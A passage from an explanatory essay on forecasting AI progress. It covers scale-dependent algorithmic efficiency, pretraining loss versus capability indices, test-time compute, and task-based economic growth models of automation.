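Defenders of effective compute have a simple reply to all this, which is to replace the number A with a function A(C). They would choose a reference algorithm, measure the gain at each scale, and define effective compute as

E = A(C) × C

In the derivation above, this gives E = C^(b/a), the computation the old method would need to match the new model. This definition is sound, and it ranks models correctly by loss because a model with a lower loss always has a higher E. However, E is then just the loss restated in units of the old method's computation, and a forecaster needs the whole curve to predict it.

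If the efficiency multiplier changes with scale, forecasters also can't project hardware and algorithms separately. Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year, b/a is 1.4, and nobody invents new algorithms. Effective compute then grows by 5^1.4, or about 9.5-fold a year, and dividing by the growth in computation gives efficiency growth of 1.9-fold a year. If computation stops growing, so does effective compute, but a forecaster who treated the 1.9 as a separate trend would expect a further 25-fold gain over the next five years. The usual threefold and sixfold yearly estimates could contain some of this error, because they come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. Epoch AI notes that statistical models of progress tend to rule out scale dependence by assumption, while methods that track the model needing the least training computation at each capability level have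 too little data to detect it.

How much this matters depends partly on whether small experiments can show how returns change with scale. The LessWrong commenter argued that returns varying with scale would be "totally fine" if they varied predictably. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ operations or fewer, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier runs of 2025. Another commenter added that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues warn that inventions which depend on scale may look modest in small tests, but their results partly support the commenters' view. Even at 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer's sixfold advantage was larger than the gain from any single component in their ablations.

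Recognizing a good invention is easier than forecasting its value, though. A researcher only needs to know that the transformer is better than the LSTM, but a forecaster has to know whether it is 100 or 1,000 times better at a scale nobody has tried. Small tests can also make an innovation look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

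### AI-driven research with a fixed amount of computation

The distinction matters most for predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, and the improved systems make further improvements, without any increase in computing hardware. These predictions depend on how fast algorithms improve while computation stays fixed. Historical estimates don't measure that rate directly, because computation was growing throughout.

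Forethought tries to separate the two using the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, or a doubling of efficiency about every 7 months. If every training run had used only 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the move to transformers, without which the doubling time would be much longer. The correction is rough, and Gundlach and colleagues themselves at one point give a gain of only 20-fold at this scale, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

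Epoch AI explains how this could change the forecast. Economists who model the feedback loop divide growth in efficiency by growth in cumulative research effort, much as Tadepalli does, and the loop speeds up only if the ratio is above 1. Suppose a forecaster credits all past progress to research and gets a ratio of 1.5. If progress at fixed computation was only 7/13 as fast, the corrected ratio is about 0.8, so the loop would not speed up. However, Epoch AI also argues that many published ratios rest on estimates of software progress that are too low, and correcting those would raise the ratio. Anson Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he previously thought but does not rule it out.

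Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, arguing that the largest past advances depended on compute. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that scientists can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford runs at the frontier. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. That helps explain how laboratories find improvements that depend on scale, but it also weakens the case for a bottleneck, because a laboratory could still run many experiments of that size with a fixed stock of chips.

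Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests thinking of each level of computation as unlocking a new pool of possible algorithms. Past progress at 10¹⁸ operations would then be weak evidence about what AI researchers might find once training runs reach 10³², even if computation stays fixed from then on. But no one has measured how rich those later pools are. The argument relies on analogies. For example, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations no other primate can.

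These estimates also concern pretraining loss, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has nothing to learn from, but nobody has measured how they change with scale. Epoch AI, however, points out that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence.

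One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research into algorithms, because the computation needed for a given capability is said to fall threefold a year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research. Efficiency under the cap would rise about 380-fold in five years if it doubled every 7 months, but only about 25-fold if it doubled every 13 months.

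*AI 2040*, a proposal Forethought discusses, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² operations by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. But larger runs would make good algorithms easier to notice, which would make that progress harder to slow. If nobody had yet discovered the transformer, a badly built one might now beat an LSTM only 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, but researchers would still notice.

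## Does effective compute track what models can do?

Forecasting what AI will be able to do requires a rule for turning effective compute into capability. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2025 benchmark study that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of capability. Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar rule for the share of tasks AI can do. Under any such rule, two AI models with the same effective compute have the same capability.

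Estimates of effective compute based on pretraining loss tracked what models could do fairly well while developers improved models mainly by pretraining them on more text with better methods. Developers now get much of their progress by training models further with reinforcement learning and letting them use more computation on each answer, and the estimates don't capture these gains.

### What pretraining loss measures

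During pretraining, a model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p on text it has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 (ln 2) if p is always 1/2, and about 1.39 (ln 4) if p is always 1/4. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 2 and 4 in these examples. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4 equally likely tokens.

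In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using loss as a shared measure of progress. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving likely continuations short codes. Pachocki thinks AI's intelligence comes mainly from training better compressors, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, which laboratories rarely do. He also proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

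The published loss figures cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

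Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This is a problem for using loss as a measure of capability, because benchmark scores rose over the same period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 has 126 points and GPT-5.2 has 152, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That 26-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2-13B, a small open model from 2023.

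Part of the flat stretch may come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens cover 10% more text on average, loss per token rises by 10% even though the model predicts the same text equally well. Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI had corrected for this, and noted that the test set was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted that.

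### Same loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons not to base a limit on it alone. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

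Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work or abandon a failing approach. These skills can't affect the published losses, because developers measure them on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins.

The table shows the models Kaplan compared, with figures from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The third column is Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. The last column is Epoch AI's public index, with its uncertainty range, as a partial check. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within one company.

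| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118 to 131) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140 to 144) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144 to 149) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131 to 139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 | 134 (129 to 139) |
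| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 | 142 (138 to 143) |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also scored clearly lower. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The public index supports both comparisons, because the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The evidence from Claude models is weaker, because the public scores aren't enough to tell whether Claude 3.6 Sonnet was better than 3.5, although 3.7 clearly was.

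These gains reflect both reinforcement learning and the extra computation the models use to answer. Epoch AI's scores are for o1 and o3 at their "high" reasoning setting and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Reinforcement learning taught the models to use that extra computation well, so the two effects are hard to separate even in principle.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum. On this view, pretraining still matters because it determines what later training starts from. Faisal notes that Anthropic's most capable internally deployed system has the lowest loss on the company's curve; loss and capability can therefore also improve together.

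Pachocki had anticipated part of Kaplan's objection. Progress outside pretraining is one of four difficulties that Pachocki's article acknowledges, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favour a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement.

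Larsen and colleagues also show how easily a developer could manipulate loss. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, since −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to decide whether a new tokenizer or a different training objective was a trick or a real improvement.

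Forecasters can't tell from a model's loss which abilities to expect, even when the loss is measured honestly. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a remainder

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

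The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. The disclosure therefore does not establish how much computation Anthropic's best model needed, but it does show that a count of operations can miss frontier models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, applied that conclusion to regulation, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company now recommends a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

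If C is smaller than outsiders thought, the formula E = A × C can still hold with a larger A. But A is then a remainder, like total factor productivity, and its value depends on how performance is measured. If performance is measured by loss, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same effective compute, which misses most of the difference between them. Using a capability index instead gives o3 far more effective compute, but only because o3 scored higher on the index. Forecasters can still extrapolate E when it is calculated from an index, but they can't use it as independent evidence of what the next model will be able to do.

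### What a capability index measures

A single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores then stalled because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. An index avoids this problem by putting old and new benchmarks on one scale.

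The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. Its basic equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − D)))

where θ is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of θ, D and s that best match all the known results at once. Not every model needs to take every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the version Anthropic uses, explains. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the method can place A and C on the same scale.

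Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and s is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50%. Adding 14 points of capability at a time would raise the score to 80%, then 94%, then 98.5%. Equal steps on the index produce shrinking gains in the score, but the odds of failure (failures per success) fall about fourfold each time. The last step may matter little to someone who needs a usable first draft, but it might matter a lot to someone who needs a reliable autopilot.

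The scale has no natural unit or zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

A straight line on the index also need not mean steady progress in anything else. For example, we could measure capability by y = e^(θ/10) instead. The equation above, rewritten in terms of y, would fit every benchmark result exactly as well. A model series that gains 14 points a year improves at a constant rate on the index, but its y grows fourfold every year. No benchmark data can determine whether progress is "really" linear or exponential, because both descriptions predict the same scores. The size of an acceleration also depends on the scale. Epoch AI finds that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, but that progress on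 METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, accelerated by only 40% that October.

With that caution, the index has been rising faster. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. In November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, about 20 points above the best score a year earlier. For OpenAI's models, the recent speed-up looks much smaller on the index than on the loss curve. Their scores rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then by roughly 20 points a year up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while loss fell seven times as fast as before.

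The frontier line also combines the histories of different companies. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks the second acceleration may have happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than because AI systems were helping with AI research, as many people believed. If so, forecasters should expect a similar one-time speedup at each laboratory that catches up, but no continuing acceleration from this cause.

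A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company could reasonably have ranked Fable 5.1 higher.

Another drawback of Anthropic's internal index is that outsiders can't check it. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the public and internal data, so the index's scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

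### Capability depends on the budget for each answer

Benchmark scores also depend on test-time computation, the amount of computation a model may use during the test. A model can use it for one longer attempt, in which it finds and fixes its mistakes, or for several separate attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect in *More compute, more capability* by running the same models with different token budgets.

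AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The models were not retrained between the two measurements, so their effective compute, as usually defined, was the same.

Progress also looked faster with a larger token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, enough to turn a doubling every five months into one every three. One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget stops the newest models from finishing tasks that only they could finish. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

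More computation doesn't improve performance on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least when feedback is weak or absent. A larger budget may therefore improve legal advice or management less than results from cybersecurity and programming suggest.

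A model therefore has a curve of score against expenditure. To compare two models, one can fix the expenditure and see which scores higher, or fix the score and see which reaches it more cheaply. The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose an older model and a newer one have these success rates on a set of tasks:

| Spending per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 40% |
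| $100 | 55% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 80% |

The older model is better by 10 percentage points at $10 a task, but the newer one is better by 25 at $1,000. To reach a 40% success rate, the older model needs $1 a task and the newer one needs $10, so efficiency appears to have fallen by a factor of ten. To reach 60%, the newer model needs $100 and the older one cannot do it at any price, so the efficiency gain is infinite.

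The example is extreme, but the comparisons agree completely only if the newer model can reach every score for the same fraction of the older model's spending. In that case, one efficiency multiplier would describe the whole improvement. Similarly, a single A describes better training methods only if they save the same proportion of computation at every scale. AISI's results don't fit that pattern. Newer models use fewer tokens on some tasks, but they also gain more from large budgets and solve tasks that older models do not.

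A forecast of capability has to account for at least training and spending per answer, and how much spending to assume depends on what the forecast is for. A company deciding whether to automate customer service cares about performance at a few cents per conversation. A government worried about a cyberattack needs to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve, even at thousands of dollars per attempt.

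### Where effective compute still works

Effective compute is still useful for planning pretraining runs, its original purpose. A laboratory can train a series of small models with one recipe, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. It can also compare recipes by cost. If better data lets a $60 million run reach a loss that would otherwise have cost $90 million, the data is worth $30 million to that run, even if nobody knows how the lower loss will affect users.

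The measure also works reasonably well for comparing models that have the same tokenizer, similar training data, the same later training and the same budget for each answer. Among such models, one with more effective compute will usually be more capable, and Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Developers can often meet these conditions when choosing between two versions of their next base model, but forecasters usually can't when comparing models from different companies or from before and after reasoning models arrived.

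## How do task-based models turn AI capability into growth forecasts?

Economists use task-based models to link AI capability to growth because nobody can convert points on a capability index directly into dollars of GDP. In these models, an economy produces output by combining many tasks, each done by people or machines. Joseph Zeira set out the formal structure in 1998. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described occupations by the tasks they involve in 2003. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later ranked tasks by how large an advantage machines have in them, and assigned machines every task above a cutoff.

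Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a recent version. In simplified form, the output of task i is

yᵢ = aᵢ × ℓᵢ + bᵢ × kᵢ

where ℓᵢ and kᵢ are the labour and capital that firms devote to the task, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how much of it one unit of each can do. If the wage is w and a unit of capital costs r to rent, the task costs w/aᵢ per unit when people do it and r/bᵢ when machines do. Firms choose whichever is cheaper.

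Suppose a lawyer who earns $60 an hour takes two hours to review a contract, so the review costs $120. An AI system that does an equally good review for $150 has no effect on output in this model, because no firm would use it. If the price falls to $50, firms switch. More capable AI raises bᵢ, but the increase affects the economy only through tasks where it makes machines cheaper than people. The model also assumes that work divides cleanly into separate tasks.

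### A shortcut for small changes

When AI makes some tasks cheaper, economists can estimate the effect on the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × proportional cost saving

If tasks worth 10% of GDP become 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 1%. People and firms will also shift spending and workers between tasks, but in a competitive economy the first small shifts add almost nothing to TFP, because each worker was already adding about as much value in one task as they would in another.

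The theorem holds only for small changes because it uses the tasks' share of GDP before the change. How that share changes as costs fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If workers can move freely, a 10% fall in the cost of the same tasks raises output by between 1.0% and 1.1%, whether the elasticity is 0.5, 1 or 2. A 90% fall raises output by 15%, 26% or 90%, respectively. At an elasticity of 2, people buy so much more of the cheap tasks that their share of spending grows from 10% to 53%. At 0.5, the share shrinks to about 3%, and further cost cuts add little to output.

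### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released as a working paper in 2024, used Hulten's theorem to forecast the effect of AI over ten years. The forecast has four inputs, two for the share of GDP and two for the cost saving:

- Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP. A task is exposed if AI could significantly reduce the time it takes, whether or not anyone uses it that way.
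- Firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of the exposed tasks.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs in those tasks.
- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value added in exposed tasks.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6% of GDP, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 14.4%. The TFP gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

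Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The lowest and highest inputs they considered plausible give 0.07 and 1.24 points a year. They also made a separate estimate from history. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it raised it as much as computers and the internet did in the United States around 2000.

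MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two forecasts. Each forecast is the product of its inputs, so the last column below shows each input's contribution to the tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
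| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |

Nearly half the gap comes from exposure, which is defined differently in the two forecasts. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks a language model could speed up. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from another 2023 study, of the abilities that jobs require. That study measured a share of tasks, and they assumed the share of GDP would be similar.

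The second input comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, in which AI would have paid for itself in only 23% of the suitable tasks at the costs of the time. Acemoglu used this figure for the whole decade, which assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. That may be too low, because it counts only cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* estimated that better efficiency alone cuts the price of running models about threefold or more a year. In the computer vision study's fastest case, where costs fall by 50% a year, the share is about 80%.

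The estimated cost savings differ because they are averages of different experiments. Acemoglu's 27% is the mean of a 40% gain in a study of professionals using ChatGPT and a 14% gain among customer service workers in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the customer service workers' gain after three months, which was 25%, and added a study of programmers that found a 56% gain. Both forecasts treat a productivity gain as an equal saving in labour costs, which overstates the saving. Someone who gets 27% more done per hour needs only 21% less time for the same work.

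### More recent inputs

The experiments behind both forecasts date from 2023 or earlier, before AI systems could complete tasks that take a person many hours. In the most recent major forecast of this kind, Korinek and colleagues update the inputs with assumed values instead of measured ones. They chose three sets of values for the period to 2030 and assigned no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | How often firms use AI for them | Cost reduction when they do | TFP gain by 2030 | GDP gain by 2030 |
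|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | 32% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all work that AI does by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports these shares as 4%, 12% and nearly a third. The modest scenario has the same exposure as Acemoglu's forecast and a similar rate of use, but it reaches almost the same TFP gain in six years instead of ten.

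Hulten's theorem approximates the full model surprisingly well. In the extreme scenario, it gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, compared with 13.4% in the full model. Although large parts of the economy change, costs fall only by about half, so spending shares don't shift enough to make the approximation inaccurate.

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable, which leads to more investment. In the extreme scenario, annual GDP growth reaches 15% by 2030. In every scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

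They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. With the median answers as inputs, the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. The survey provides evidence of what the public expects, not of cost savings.

None of these forecasts derives the share of tasks from a capability score. Epoch AI's GATE model derives it from effective compute, but with thresholds that nobody has measured. If a forecaster learned that next year's model would score 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would still have to guess which row of the table to use.

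### What happens when tasks become free

Hulten's theorem can't describe an economy in which machines do half of all tasks at almost no cost. For that, economists need an equation for how tasks combine. Most use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If all tasks are equally important, it is

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output. When σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, so Y is 1 divided by the average of 1/yᵢ.

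Suppose people do every task at first and produce one unit of each, so that Y = 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them for free, so 1/yᵢ falls to zero for those tasks. If the displaced workers don't move to the other tasks, the average of 1/yᵢ is 0.5 and output doubles. If they do move, each of the other tasks gets twice as much labour and 1/yᵢ falls to 0.5 there, so the average becomes 0.25 and output quadruples.

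If 95% of tasks become free, output rises 20-fold when workers stay and 400-fold when they move. In general, when a fraction f of tasks becomes free, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move.

| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 95% free, workers stay | 95% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 72 |
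| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, making even one task free would make output infinite. If it is below 1, output stays finite as long as any task still needs people.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and displaced workers do not move to other work, the gain is 1/(1 − f). Boaz Barak used the same formula as an upper bound when estimating how much automating an industry could raise GDP. The gain can exceed that bound if tasks substitute for one another more easily or if displaced workers are useful elsewhere.

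### Weak links in past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks weak links when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, because the scarcest tasks then limit output however plentiful the others become. They use an elasticity of 0.3. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. In their model, if AI did the cognitive half of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 19%.

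But that calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same equation would give a gain of 48%. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 50% if they stayed idle and would double if they moved. In practice, the result would fall between these extremes, because an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

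To test whether weak links mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti split US TFP growth since 1950 into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machine advantage

The baseline combines people's improvement at the tasks they do with all other sources of productivity growth. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

In private business, labour productivity adjusted for labour's share of income grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which left more labour for each of the others. In the model, this added 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points to growth, so the baseline is 2.3 − 2.4, or about −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, 1.3 points above the baseline. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, so the machine advantage must have been about 1.3/0.35, or roughly 3.7% a year. Jones and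 Tonetti get 3.6% from unrounded data.

By this account, growth came almost entirely from handing tasks to machines that then kept improving. The switch itself adds nothing, because firms automate a task when a machine costs the same as a person, so the gain comes only as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had improved at the same rate, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks already automated by 1950, but people would have spent almost nothing on those tasks.

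These results depend heavily on the 1.7% automation rate, which comes from what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in different decades. For private business, the answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate were half as high, the machine advantage would fall from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and the baseline would explain nearly all of TFP growth.

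The result also depends on the elasticity. At 0.1, freezing automation removes 57% of TFP growth instead of 87%. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft used 0.5 and got 134%, which is possible because the baseline was then well below zero. They warned there that the ChatGPT estimates were the main "weak link" in their results. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past economic growth to automation, though economic growth, unlike TFP growth, includes increases in labour and capital. The evidence suggests that automation has contributed to growth but doesn't establish how much.

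### From past automation to future growth

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, using a version of their model in which firms and laboratories spend part of the economy's output on producing new ideas, which improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on ideas. AI can therefore speed up research as well as the production of goods.

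The model gives two forecasts, based on different assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines everywhere keep the 3.6% advantage estimated for private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the advantage was 9.5%. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

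Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating without limit. If Φ is below 1, and the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. For private business, the approximation puts Φ at (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. The full calculation gives 0.95, so the economy would eventually grow 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as fast as the population, or 19% a year with population growth of 1%. If Φ were 0.90, the economy would grow by 9% a year.

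The long-run forecast is therefore very sensitive to small errors. Replacing the elasticity of 0.3 with the January draft's 0.5 raises the approximate Φ for private business from about 1 to 1.3, which makes growth explode. The rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, is also a guess, which Jones and Tonetti say they chose "via introspection".

Their forecasts for the next few decades depend less on the elasticity. Output in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above it in the March draft. At the private business speed, the forecasts for the first 75 years are also almost the same whether machines eventually do all tasks, all but 3%, or a share that approaches 100% without reaching it. The speed of automation matters much more. At the computer industry's speed, Φ is about 2, but even then the explosion takes about 40 years because people are still needed for some tasks until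 near the end of that period.

Charles Jones (2026) illustrates the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with matrix inversion. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a great deal only once machines do the vast majority of such remaining tasks.

### Can past elasticities describe full automation?

Jones and Tonetti support their elasticity between tasks with estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour. One review of such estimates puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These should be upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute.

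The other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and the price of computing has fallen sharply. Yet the share of private business income that pays for computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computing got cheaper.

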